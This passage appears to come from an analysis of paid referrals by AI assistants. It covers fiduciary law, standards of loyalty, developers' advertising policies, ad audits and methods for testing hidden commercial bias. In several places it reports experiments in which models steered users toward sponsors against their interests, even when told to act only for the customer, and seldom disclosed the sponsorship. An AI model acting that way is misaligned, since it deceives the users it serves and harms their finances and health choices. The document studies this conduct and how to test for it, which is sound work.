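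Two older lines of cases favour the user. In an 1899 case that the court discussed, a buyer agreed to take a pair of horses if a veterinary surgeon certified them as sound, and the surgeon accepted a payment from the seller. The court treated the surgeon as the buyer's fiduciary. Similarly, advice on whether a rash needs a dermatologist is unreliable if it comes from someone the dermatologist pays. In *Wood*, a 2021 case on mortgage brokers, the trial judges found that the brokers, who had told borrowers they would be "acting on your behalf", owed a fiduciary duty. The Supreme Court rejected the Court of Appeal's later reasoning in that case, but it distinguished such brokers from car dealers because the brokers provided brokerage as a separate service.

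The court also left open the possibility of a fiduciary duty in services that only someone who sets personal interests aside could sensibly provide. Triage is a good candidate because a user can't bargain over whether she is ill, as she could over the price of a car.

However, the court listed search engines among the businesses that influence decisions without owing loyalty, because they choose the order of results but promise nothing about whose interests they serve. A company would argue that its assistant is a search engine that gives its results in full sentences. The comparison is weak if the assistant asks about symptoms, remembers last month's conversation and recommends one doctor, but stronger if it lists ten doctors.

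An English court would probably not find a fiduciary duty based on an assistant's friendly manner alone, since "I'm here to help" is a weaker promise than the one in the car dealer's document. A user would have a much better case if she paid for the service and the company advertised it as her advocate.

A user's claim that she is owed a fiduciary duty could be stronger if the assistant books the appointment for her. DeMott (2007) explains in *Disloyal Agents* that a common-law agent has the power to affect the principal's legal relations, whereas a garage mechanic or an architect may exercise discretion for a client without having that power. An assistant that only recommends dermatologists resembles the architect. If it accepts a clinic's cancellation terms on the user's behalf, the company that runs the assistant begins to look like her agent. An agent's duty of loyalty extends to everything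 connected with the task, which should include choosing the clinic.

### Four arguments for a duty

Legal scholars have also tried to justify the duty on other grounds. The oldest of these arguments is based on the data that companies collect from users. In 2016 Jack Balkin, an American law professor, proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries". He argued that users have to reveal a great deal about themselves to these companies, that the companies know far more about users than users know about them, and that the companies invite trust by presenting themselves as competent and reliable. Doctors and lawyers owe duties to their patients and clients for much the same reasons. Balkin concluded that online companies should owe duties too, though narrower ones, and he did not think they had to give up advertising.

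His argument applies well to a user who has described her symptoms, income and insurance. But a duty about information doesn't obviously prohibit a referral fee. A company could keep her medical details confidential and still send her to the dermatologist who pays the most.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that AI agents reproduce familiar problems of delegation. An agent usually knows more about what it is doing than the person who delegated the task, and that person has to leave some decisions to its discretion, so the agent may serve someone else. People can reward human agents for good results, monitor their work and sue them if they cheat. Kolt argues that these remedies may work badly on AI agents, because their decisions are hard to interpret and are made at a speed and scale that people can't easily supervise. Kolt concludes that society needs new technical and legal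 infrastructure to make agents' conduct visible and assign liability for it.

This argument supports rules on loyalty, but it doesn't establish that a court should find a fiduciary duty. It also needs some adjustment for referrals, because the company that runs the assistant collects the fee and does respond to money and lawsuits, so the usual remedies can still work on it.

Erickson, writing in May 2026, argues that a company that builds a conversational assistant to look like an adviser should accept an adviser's responsibilities. His premise is that people must rely on experts whose work they can't judge, and that the law makes many of those experts fiduciaries because they could exploit that reliance. Companies now design assistants to seem understanding, attentive and competent, like a human adviser.

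He would require a company to disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it or decline to answer. For example, a platform funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding to a user who asked about small-business loans. The Restatement requires more of an agent, who must also get the principal's consent and deal fairly with her. Disclosure alone would do little for the user in the sponsored-loan experiments who needed money for a brother's insulin, because recommending those loans would still have been bad advice.

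Erickson also responds to the worry that a loyal assistant would become overbearing. He compares such an assistant to a responsible adviser who warns a client about the risks of vaping but still answers the client's question. Similarly, if a user insists on seeing a dermatologist when a cream would do, the assistant should tell her that and then help her find a dermatologist.

Lange makes the most systematic case for a fiduciary duty in a paper from August 2026. He starts from the company's control over the assistant's behaviour, memory and persona, which it can change at any time. Users are vulnerable to these choices because they can't inspect the assistant's training or verify whose interests it serves. They also come to rely on the company as they share personal information and build a history with the assistant. Lange recognises that these facts don't establish a fiduciary duty on their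 own, since employers have discretion over their employees' interests without being their fiduciaries. The company must also have undertaken to act for the user, and he thinks it does so by designing a product that presents itself as acting for her and invites her to rely on it.

An English court might not accept this step, given how little weight the judgment gave to the car dealer's written assurances. Lange, however, proposes standards for how developers should organise themselves and does not claim that users could already sue. The judgment shows that the undertaking is the premise most in need of support, though it doesn't refute a moral duty.

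Lange's threshold also excludes some users. Whether an assistant meets it depends on what the company built the assistant for, how much personal disclosure it invites and how long the company expects people to use it. A general-purpose assistant would meet the threshold for someone who has used it for months, but might not for a stranger who asks one question about a rash, even though a paid referral could mislead her just as badly.

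Lange's treatment of conflicts of interest is the most useful part of his argument for referrals. He holds that a company must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that it doesn't affect decisions, for instance by separating the teams responsible for revenue from those that design the assistant's behaviour and having outsiders review the training. If neither is possible, it must stop the activity. Lange is mainly concerned with assistants that developers train to keep users engaged, where the commercial goal is hard to separate from the product. A company can refuse a booking fee, so his test requires it to do so, and separating the sales team from the ranking team would not be enough. But if the company trained its model to produce bookings, refusing the fee later would leave the bias in the model.

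### Which company would owe the duty

One objection is that software cannot owe anyone a duty. Kleinberger (2011) writes in a textbook on agency law that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Powell explains that an agent must be a person in the legal sense, and that the Restatement treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

The objection is correct, but it only determines who owes the duty. Erickson replies that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy the assistant. Investment advice already provides a model. Cato Institute's *AI will revolutionise financial advice* points to 2017 guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission on "robo-advisers", automated programs that manage investments. When a registered investment adviser runs such a program, American law imposes fiduciary duties on the firm, and nobody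 has to decide whether the program is capable of loyalty.

Agency law can also guide engineers without applying directly to software. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat it as a specification of harms to avoid. They find that computer science addresses some of the law's concerns well, for example through technical limits on what an agent may do, but lacks an account of loyalty and conflicts of interest, which they would add to model training. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) identifies the same gap and warns of unintended effects in agents that shop online. Training alone is unlikely to be enough, though. In the flight experiments, many models favoured sponsors even when the system prompt told them to act only in the customer's interests.

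It is harder to say which company owes the duty. *AI Agents are not ready* contrasts the usual human case, where one principal deals with one agent, with an AI agent, where one company may train the model, another host it and a third build the product. The marketplace that supplies the dermatologists adds a fourth. Lange would assign each duty to whoever controls the relevant decision, so a clinic chain would be responsible for a sponsorship sentence it added to the system prompt, and the developer for a preference that came from training. This is sensible in principle, but a user who sees only three names can't tell which company caused the bias.

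The Restatement could spare her that task. It makes an agent responsible to the principal for the conduct of a subagent, someone the agent appoints to carry out part of the work. If the assistant's company had undertaken to find her a dermatologist and passed the search to a marketplace, she could argue that the company is responsible for the marketplace's paid placements. The company would reply that the marketplace is an independent supplier, which may well be true.

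### The operator's own representative

A clinic chain could object that its assistant already has a principal, the chain itself. The chain writes the system prompt, pays for the model and can switch it off. In this respect the assistant is like a receptionist, and nobody expects a receptionist to recommend a competing clinic.

Courts have begun to treat chatbots as speaking for the companies that deploy them. Desai and Riedl cite the case of Air Canada, which had to honour a discount that its chatbot had wrongly described to a passenger. That ruling protects users from false statements, but it doesn't entitle them to loyalty, and if anything it confirms that the chatbot represented the airline.

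However, the fact that the assistant works for an operator doesn't settle what the operator owes the user. A law firm's receptionist works for the firm, and the firm still owes its clients a fiduciary duty. The operator's duty depends on whether it has undertaken to act for the user. A clinic chain that offers to book a user with one of its own doctors has not done so, but if it offers an independent assessment of whether she needs a doctor at all, she has a reasonable argument that it has.

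One agent may also serve both sides of a transaction, but the Restatement then requires it to deal fairly with each, tell each that it is acting for the other and disclose whatever would reasonably affect their judgement. An assistant that represented both the user and dermatologist B would have to tell the user about B, and probably also that A was the better match, so B would have little reason to pay it for representation.

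### Shareholders and users

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in 2019. They mainly objected that directors already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company profits by exploiting its users, a director can't be loyal to both the company and its users. Doctors face less of a conflict because their income doesn't usually depend on harming patients.

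The objection that a company cannot owe loyalty to both its shareholders and its users has a fairly good legal answer. Directors must pursue profit within the law, and shareholders have no right to profits made by breaking it. If a statute or a court gave users a right to loyalty, the company would have to pursue profit within that limit, as a carmaker does with safety rules. Incorporated law firms and investment advisers already operate this way.

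The practical side of the objection is harder to answer, since a company that earns most of its revenue from decisions in which it has a conflict of interest will interpret its duty as narrowly as it can. But Khan and Pozen were writing about platforms that depended on targeted advertising. Referral fees may be a small part of an assistant's revenue, and the company can replace them with subscriptions or labelled advertisements. Their objection is therefore strongest against a free assistant whose main income comes from bookings.

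They also doubted that anyone could enforce such duties across millions of users. The remedies for disloyalty would make claims easier to prove. In the earlier example of over-referral, 50,000 users lost a total of $1 million while the intermediary collected $2 million in fees. To win compensation, users would have to show what the assistant would have told them without the fee. A fiduciary must hand over an unauthorised profit regardless of loss, so users could instead claim the $2 million and prove the amount from the intermediary's accounts. Each user's share would be $40, too little to sue over alone, so the rule would need group lawsuits or a regulator to have much effect.

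Finally, Khan and Pozen feared that the fiduciary label would distract legislators from stronger measures. This is a real risk for referral fees. American mortgage law already prohibits payments for steering even when the borrower knows about them, whereas a fiduciary may keep a payment if the principal gives informed consent. Replacing the mortgage rule with a general duty of loyalty would therefore weaken borrowers' protection. Lange offers his duties as a complement to regulation, but this avoids the problem only if legislators also treat them as a complement.

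### Consent in the small print

If a company is already a fiduciary, an attempt to escape the duty by putting consent in its terms of service should fail. The Supreme Court held that partial disclosure is no defence to a bribery claim because the defence requires fully informed consent. Even under the looser test of unfairness, the court gave little weight to the sentence about commission that Johnson never read.

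Proper consent would have to come at the time of the referral. The assistant might tell the user that B pays $60 if she books, that A pays nothing and seems a slightly better match, and that a cream might work as well as either. Few users would then choose B, so a fee for steering users would be almost worthless. A flat fee could still work, because someone who clearly needs a dermatologist may not mind that whichever one she picks will pay $40.

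Terms of service are more dangerous when they prevent the duty from arising at all. The Supreme Court stressed that a fiduciary duty must fit the contract between the parties. It treated the dealers' disclosure that they might take commission as evidence that they had not undertaken a duty of loyalty. A company could therefore write that its assistant only provides information, does not act for the user and may earn money from providers. The statement about earning money would be too vague to obtain the user's consent if the company were a fiduciary, but it could help the company avoid becoming one.

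Lange takes the opposite view, that an undertaking made through design binds a company even if its terms disavow it. There is a good argument for this when the terms contradict everything else the user sees, because a company shouldn't be able to advertise a trusted adviser and then deny in its terms that it provides one. But the car-finance judgment suggests that English courts would read the contract first, so a dependable duty would probably require a statute that companies cannot disclaim.

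Such a statute would have to define which assistants it covers. If it applied whenever an assistant gave personal advice, a cautious company might stop suggesting professionals, and a homeowner facing foreclosure would lose a referral to a lawyer she needed. A narrower rule could apply only when the company, or another company in its group, stands to gain from the referral. A company that took no money from lawyers could then let its assistant recommend one without taking on a fiduciary's legal risk.

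## Four standards of loyalty compared

Where the law imposes no duty of loyalty, a company must still decide how much payment may affect its assistant's referrals. Its promise to users usually amounts to one of four standards, which range from loose to strict.

| Standard | What a provider's payment may change |
|---|---|
| No deception | Anything, as long as the assistant states nothing false and creates no false impression |
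| Disclosed partiality | Anything, as long as the assistant tells the user about the payment |
| Answer independence | Only a labelled advertisement beside the answer |
| Best interest | No step of the referral, including whether to refer the user and who is in the candidate set |

A strict reading of answer independence would also forbid limiting the candidates to paying providers, because a different set of candidates would produce a different answer. But companies usually promise independence from advertisers, and a law firm that pays to join a directory isn't an advertiser in the usual sense, so the promise may not cover it. The best-interest standard does, because it applies to every step of the referral. An assistant meets it if it would refer the same users to the same professionals even if nobody paid.

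### A tenant with an eviction notice

Suppose a tenant owes $2,400 in rent and has a court hearing in ten days. She pastes the notice into an assistant on a legal-help platform and asks what to do. Law firms pay the platform $80 for each client who books, and one of them would represent her for $900. A legal aid office two miles away would represent her for free and has an opening on Monday, but it doesn't pay the platform.

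| Step | No deception | Disclosed partiality | Answer independence | Best interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to refer her | The $80 may tip the decision | The $80 may tip the decision if she knows about it | The $80 may not affect the advice | The $80 may not affect the advice |
| Candidate set | Paying firms only | Paying firms only, with a notice | Perhaps paying firms only, if the company doesn't count directory fees as advertising | Legal aid and firms that don't pay as well |
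| Ranking | The highest payer may come first, but not as the "best match" | The highest payer may come first, marked as paid | By suitability | By suitability |
| What she sees | Three firms | Three firms and a sentence about the $80 | Three firms and perhaps a labelled advertisement | Legal aid first, with a firm as a fallback |

Under the first standard, the tenant could pay $900 for help she could have had for free, without reading a false sentence. But even this standard rules out some ordinary sales language. For example, the assistant couldn't introduce the three firms as "the help available near you", because that would create a false impression.

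Under disclosed partiality, she learns why the firms are on the list, but not who is missing from it. She may also overlook the notice, as many users overlooked labels in the experiments. Answer independence protects her from a bad ranking. But if the directory contains only paying firms, the assistant might recommend the most suitable of them, which charges $600, and she would still pay $600 more than she had to.

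The best-interest standard doesn't always put legal aid first. If the office had a three-week waiting list, the hearing would be over before anyone there saw her, and the $900 firm could be the right referral. The platform could then keep its $80, because the fee didn't affect the referral. A fiduciary would still need her informed consent to keep it.

The decision to refer matters less here than it did for the rash, since someone with a hearing in ten days very probably needs a lawyer. But a local emergency fund might pay the $2,400 and end the case. An assistant that took the $80 into account would have a reason to suggest the lawyer and leave out the fund.

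### What developers promise

"Answer independence" is OpenAI's term for one of five principles in its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Under this principle, advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI optimises for what is most helpful to the user. The document announced in January that advertisements were coming to the free version of ChatGPT and to Go, an $8-a-month plan.

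If applied consistently, the part about helpfulness would come close to the best-interest standard. But the principle mentions no payments other than advertising. When OpenAI introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, merchants paid a fee on each sale. OpenAI said that products with the checkout got no preference in the results. But having the checkout was one of the factors used to rank merchants selling the same product. A similar rule for lawyers would favour firms that accept bookings through ChatGPT, and any fee would be charged on those bookings.

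OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, also limits the goals they may pursue. Its 2025 versions barred the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own. That rule covers a model that learns to sell without being asked, but not one that follows an operator's instruction to mention partner firms.

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertising. Users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers would not influence the answers, and Claude would not include product placements that users hadn't asked for. Anthropic gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping, where an assistant with advertising would have a reason to look for a sale as well as the causes. The promise goes further than OpenAI's because it rules out advertisements as well as their influence on answers. It still allows purchases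 and bookings that the user requests, so it doesn't determine which marketplace Claude should search for a dermatologist.

Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that Anthropic's ad-free status won't last, because OpenAI reversed its position on ads. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" in 2024, less than two years before his company adopted it. This prediction is speculative, but it is fair to give less weight to a promise that a company can withdraw without penalty.

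Google's and Meta's statements are harder to place among the four standards. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google had kept advertisements out of the Gemini app but included them in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. That was Google's practice at the time and doesn't commit it to any standard for referrals. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant to personalise advertisements on its other services, except conversations on subjects such as health, religion and politics. This rule restricts Meta's use of conversations but doesn't rule out payment affecting the assistant's answers.

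### Who may advertise in ChatGPT, and where

OpenAI's promise about answers has stayed the same since January, but its rules on advertisements have loosened considerably. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that advertisements would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The table lists later changes, taken mainly from the changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026).

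| Month in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | OpenAI publishes its first advertising policies |
| April | Conversations about medical, legal and financial advice are no longer off limits by default |
| July | OpenAI clarifies which health and financial advertisers it may approve |
| August | Licensed lawyers in the United States may advertise |
| September | OpenAI reserves the right to refuse advertisements that conflict with its business interests |
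| November | OpenAI adds detail on sensitive conversations and advertisers' duties |

OpenAI's rule on ChatGPT ads from lawyers changed more than once. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* reported that a version of the policy from after late April listed legal services among the categories OpenAI might approve. TechWyse's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers* then reported that the July policy banned them completely. In August, OpenAI lifted the ban for American lawyers.

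In the United States, OpenAI can now approve individual hospitals, urgent care centres, dentists, opticians, health insurers and companies that sell medical tests to advertise. The list doesn't include ordinary medical practices or therapists, so the dermatologist in the rash example probably couldn't advertise unless he offered minor cosmetic procedures. OpenAI may also ask advertisers for proof of a licence.

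The placement rules are meant to separate general questions from personal ones. An OpenAI spokesperson told Marketing Brew that general questions about exercise or diet may count as non-sensitive. OpenAI still excludes conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend, and conversations that reveal serious financial hardship, "housing instability" or "urgent legal jeopardy". Search Engine Journal points out that these rules no longer keep advertisements away from medical advice in the way the launch announcement described.

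The tenant should therefore see no advertisement in ChatGPT, because her notice reveals both unstable housing and a legal emergency. But if she is embarrassed and asks only how much notice a landlord has to give in Ohio, OpenAI could reasonably treat this as a general legal question and show her a law firm. The exclusion gives more protection to people who explain their situation than to people who hide it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how a model can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions, and no rule based on the wording of a question can fully solve that problem.

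OpenAI prohibits all advertisements from governments and organisations affiliated with them, including information about public services. A private eviction lawyer could buy the space below the question about Ohio but a city's tenant helpline couldn't, so it is more important for the answer itself to mention free help.

A company that passes users on to other providers must disclose this role before it collects their personal information, and it must not present itself as the provider. Under this rule, the legal-help platform could advertise if it told the tenant that a separate firm would represent her, but it wouldn't have to tell her that the firm pays $80.

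### How ChatGPT selects an advertisement

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), OpenAI separates advertisements from answers partly by running them on separate services, models and code, so a failure on the advertising side doesn't delay the answer.

The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find possible advertisements. A language model trained for the task then reads the conversation and nominates candidates. Checks remove those that are ineligible, irrelevant, over budget or duplicated. An auction determines the winner and the price, and another model writes a neutral introduction. The advertisement appears below the answer unless it fails a final check for appropriateness or arrives too late.

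The auction weighs relevance as well as money. Flow Agency, a marketing firm, quotes guidance apparently from OpenAI that describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI's exact formula is not public, but such auctions commonly multiply the bid by a relevance score. Under that formula, a law firm that bids $5 with a relevance of 0.6 scores 3.0, and a firm that bids $4 with a relevance of 0.9 scores 3.6 and wins. The winner pays only enough to match its rival's score, which is 3.0 divided by 0.9, or about $3.33. A more relevant firm can therefore win with a lower bid, though a large enough bid can still outweigh relevance.

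This design removes the most direct way for payment to influence the answer, because the model that writes the answer doesn't have to receive anything like the sponsorship sentence in the flight experiments. The advertising system still reads the conversation, but OpenAI says that advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks.

Payment could still influence the answer in other ways, such as through training that rewarded the answering model for advertising revenue. No public evidence indicates that OpenAI does this, but outsiders can't inspect the training. The separation also covers only OpenAI's own advertisements, not the kind that Pouryousef and colleagues found in the results of outside tools.

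Newer formats bring the advertiser closer to the conversation. In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which users can talk to after clicking on an advertisement. A tenant who clicked on a law firm's advertisement could then describe her case to the firm's sponsored agent. Answer independence would cover ChatGPT's reply before the click, but it is unclear what would cover the agent's replies afterwards. OpenAI also promises in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users.

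### What outside measurements show

Researchers and marketing firms have started to record ChatGPT's ads, but their estimates of how often the ads appear differ. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* drew on 401,000 prompts from May and June. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads are showing up* reported ads for about one in five of 500 questions. Seer Interactive's *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (2026) found that the share rose significantly over about two weeks. An estimate therefore depends on when a firm measured, and probably on which questions it asked.

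The figures most relevant to referrals come from a company that sells search-marketing software. Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, analysed 50,006 commercial prompts collected on July 23. ChatGPT showed advertisements on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts, while Google's AI Mode, a chatbot version of its search engine, showed them on 2.64%. The difference shows that two companies can set very different limits on health advertising. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its own rules, because a commercial health question needn't reveal anyone's illness.

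Every advertisement in Deda's data appeared below the answer. The answer cited the advertiser's website in only 3.63% of cases and mentioned the brand in 4.44%.

These findings fit OpenAI's promise but can't confirm it, because we don't know what ChatGPT would have answered if the same companies had not advertised. Payment had no effect if their brands would have appeared in 4.44% of the answers anyway, but it more than doubled the rate if they would have appeared in only 2%. The figures also don't cover fees other than advertising.

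*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an academic audit, examined who sees the advertisements. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 advertisements from more than 127,000 conversations, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The advertisements were clearly separate from the answers. Accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive them, and the odds fell by about 2% for every additional $1,000 of median household income. At that rate, the odds would be about 64% lower in a neighbourhood with an income $50,000 higher (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

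The audit couldn't determine why. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or the system may have assigned the accounts different values. Simulated accounts also behave differently from people, who return to old conversations and click on things they want.

### The case for looser standards

Fees and advertisements pay for assistants that people can use for free. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, many of whom could not or would not pay for a subscription. Someone $2,400 behind on her rent is one example. She may still learn from a free platform with a biased list that she must attend the hearing, which could be worth more to her than an unbiased list she can't afford to see.

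A rough calculation strengthens the argument. Suppose 1,000 tenants use the platform and its general advice is worth $200 to each of them. Suppose also that in 100 bookings, a tenant pays $900 for a lawyer when legal aid would have served as well. The tenants gain $200,000 from the advice and lose $90,000 on those bookings, so together they are $110,000 better off with the biased platform than with none. A standard that forced it to close would harm them.

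A network that charges lawyers for placement can also use the fees to check that a lawyer's licence is valid, that he takes eviction cases and that he is free before the hearing. A list from the open web might include a lawyer whom the bar has suspended, or a legal aid office that stopped accepting clients last month. The tenant has only ten days left and could lose her home if she makes three calls to people who can't help. A closed list of available lawyers might serve her better than a complete list that nobody has checked.

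New providers also need a way to be found. AI models favour familiar brands and high ratings, so a good lawyer who opened her practice in March may never appear in an answer, and without clients she can't get the reviews that would help her appear. Paid placement lets her reach her first clients, and she has more reason to pay for it if she expects them to be satisfied. OpenAI makes a similar argument for small businesses, which it describes as a material share of its advertising business.

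Enforcement is another argument for a modest standard. A regulator can see whether an advertisement has a label, but not whether a fee influenced a decision inside a company's software. A strict standard that nobody can check may give an advantage to companies that quietly break it, because honest competitors give up the revenue. On this view, a modest rule that everyone follows protects users better than an ambitious one that fails in practice.

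### Replies

A platform can be funded without biased referrals, so comparing a biased platform only with no platform, as in the argument from free access, leaves out other options. In the example, the 100 bad bookings cost tenants $90,000 and bring in only $8,000 in fees. The platform could raise that $8,000 by charging each of the 1,000 tenants $8, or by selling labelled advertisements. It could also keep the fees from bookings by tenants who don't qualify for legal aid and need a private lawyer anyway. Meeting the best-interest standard would then cost it $8,000, which is unlikely to force it to close.

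OpenAI funds part of ChatGPT's free service with advertisements and still promises independent answers, so the need for revenue doesn't by itself justify letting businesses pay to influence them. OpenAI also offers free users a version without advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages.

Even separate advertising can harm users. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a single AI company that sells several plans, each with its own price, quality and amount of advertising. Advertising lets the company serve people who wouldn't buy a subscription. But if it improves the plan that carries advertisements, fewer people will pay to avoid them, so it has a reason to hold that plan's quality down. In the model, advertising can widen access while leaving other users worse off, including subscribers who never see an advertisement. This result depends on the company having no competitors, whereas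 chatbot companies today do have them.

The pressure to loosen the rules could also grow. OpenAI's advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August, or about $1 for each weekly user. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports a goal of $100 billion by 2030. With the current 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be about $83 each, not far below the $96 a year that Go costs. A company under that pressure may well keep its promise on answers, but it will have much more to gain from interpreting it narrowly.

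Checking licences and availability is worth paying for, but it doesn't require a closed list. The platform could check the legal aid office as carefully as it checks the firms, and recover the cost from the fees it earns elsewhere. If the platform can't check the office, it could still mention it and tell the tenant to call today because the office may be full.

The argument about new providers is the best one for advertising, but it is weaker for paid placement in the answer, because a labelled advertisement gives the new lawyer a chance without misrepresenting her as the assistant's choice. The auction may not favour newcomers much. In Deda's data, the stock-trading company Robinhood bought 52.24% of the finance advertisements, and one comparison site, BestMoney, bought at least 13.56% of all the advertisements. A platform that wanted to help new lawyers could reserve a free place for one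 of them, chosen at random from those who are equally suitable.

The hardest objection to answer is that a best-interest promise is worth little if nobody can test it. The evidence so far on ChatGPT's answers can't settle whether even the weaker promise holds. That is a reason to build better tests, but it doesn't make the label an adequate substitute, because the tenant would remain unaware of legal aid however well a regulator enforced the label.

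### What an operator may tell the model to do

Many referrals will come from operators who build on someone else's model, so the developer's rules for operators matter as much as its own advertising policy. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets operators restrict and adjust what Claude does for users, but not turn Claude against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, and direct them to emergency services when a life is at risk, and it must not deceive or manipulate them in ways that harm them. The ban on deception covers false impressions created through true statements or selective framing.

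Under these rules, Claude would treat some of the eviction platform's instructions differently from others. It could probably follow an instruction to recommend only partner firms, just as a shop's assistant recommends the shop's own products. If the platform told it not to discuss legal aid, Claude could comply but should tell the tenant that it can't cover every kind of help. It should refuse to tell her that no free help exists, or to frighten her into booking a lawyer tonight.

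The constitution therefore holds operators to a minimum standard somewhat stricter than a ban on deception. It doesn't clearly require Claude to volunteer that a firm has paid, and it doesn't require the platform to add legal aid to its directory. The general warning could help the tenant if it prompts her to search elsewhere, but she might not know what to search for.

A written minimum doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it, either. Claude 4.5 Opus, released before this constitution, seldom disclosed the sponsorship in the flight experiments. A more honest model would still depend on the operator for its list of lawyers. If the operator gives it only three paying firms, the model can describe them accurately and warn that the list is incomplete, but it can't tell the tenant that the office two miles away has an opening on Monday.

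## Testing for hidden commercial bias

A single conversation can't show whether a company keeps its promise of loyalty. Suppose an assistant recommends dermatologist B to the user with the rash, although A suits her better. The reason may be the $60 that B pays, but B may also have the more familiar name, or the model may have made a mistake. An experiment can separate payment from the other explanations by changing who pays and keeping everything else the same.

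### Matched conversations

The test team writes a case consisting of the user's messages and profiles of the dermatologists the assistant can choose from. Clinicians rate how well each dermatologist suits the user, without knowing who will pay for placement. The team then runs the same conversation many times. Before each run, a random number generator selects one dermatologist, or none, as the one who pays, and shuffles the order of the profiles. The team records whom the assistant recommends.

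A test has to introduce payment at the same point as the real product does. If an operator names its paying partners in the system prompt, testers change those names. If a marketplace uses fees to help rank professionals, testers change a professional's fee in its data and run the real ranking code.

The table shows invented results for the three dermatologists from the earlier ranking example, whose match quality is 0.90, 0.84 and 0.70.

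| Who pays | Recommends A | Recommends B | Recommends C | Average match quality | Sponsored lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.868 | – |
| A | 90% | 7% | 3% | 0.890 | 20 points |
| B | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.860 | 30 points |
| C | 50% | 15% | 35% | 0.821 | 25 points |

The model chooses B 50% of the time when B pays and 20% when nobody pays, a sponsored lift of 30 points. C's lift is smaller, but C's payment harms the user more. It lowers average match quality by 0.047, a loss of $47 if a full point is worth $1,000 to her. By the same measure, B's payment costs her $8. A's payment benefits her by $22 because the model then chooses the best dermatologist more often. A team should therefore report the user's loss as well as the lift.

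If each dermatologist is equally likely to pay, the average loss is about $11. In a real market, weaker dermatologists may pay more often, so the team should weight the rows by how often each dermatologist actually pays.

The runs without a payer matter too. Wu and colleagues drew their sponsors at random but had no such runs. Without them, a team using the table could only compare B's 50% when it pays with its average of 11% when a rival pays. The resulting 39 points would overstate the lift, because a rival's payment also lowers B's rate.

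A team can also run each case twice, once with the payment and once without. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) used a similar test for travel assistants. The same simulated traveller considered the same package twice, once after a message from an assistant that knew about commissions and once after a plain factual description. Across 143 pairs, the assistant's message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points (p = 0.003) when one model played the traveller and by 3.50 points when another did.

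Liu used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where the decision changed. A rise of 3.50 points is a net change of five decisions. Even if these were the only changes, a result this one-sided would occur by chance 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6% of the time, so this run could not have reached significance at the 5% level. In a larger run of 270 pairs, eight decisions changed, all towards accepting, which would occur by chance 0.8% of the time. But a team should fix the number of pairs in advance, because adding pairs until a result becomes significant produces false alarms.

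Liu compared a sales message with a bare description, so the two differed in more than payment. In a referral test, the same assistant should write both answers, with the fee set to zero for one.

### Why the payer must be random

Models already favour well-known names that pay nothing, so a team that only checked whether paying providers do well would find apparent bias almost everywhere. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. The models picked the real brand in all 670 trials, whereas a model without a preference would have picked it about 10% of the time.

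A slightly higher rating was enough to break this pattern. An invented product rated 0.1 stars higher won 64.3% of the trials, and Chu and Hou estimate that a lead of 0.075 stars would make the odds even. With the 0.1-star lead, the invented product won 92% of trials on GPT-4o-mini but only 22% on Claude. Across 14,395 trials, product details such as rating and price explained 82.4% of the variation in rank, position in the list explained 6.5%, and brand explained 1.2%.

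Brand, like a small payment weight, acts mainly as a tie-breaker. A large clinic chain is also more likely than a solo practice to have a famous name and a marketing budget, so without random assignment a team could easily mistake the effect of the name for the effect of the fee.

The profiles must also be equally flattering, because in the same experiments, marketing copy that cited invented clinical evidence had about the same effect as 0.17 extra stars.

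*The Popular Get More Popular* distinguishes a preference for brands with a large market share from an advantage for any brand that the model recognises from training. Using only invented practices removes both effects, but then the test can't measure what happens to real ones. A team can use real names if it assigns them to profiles at random, as it does the payments.

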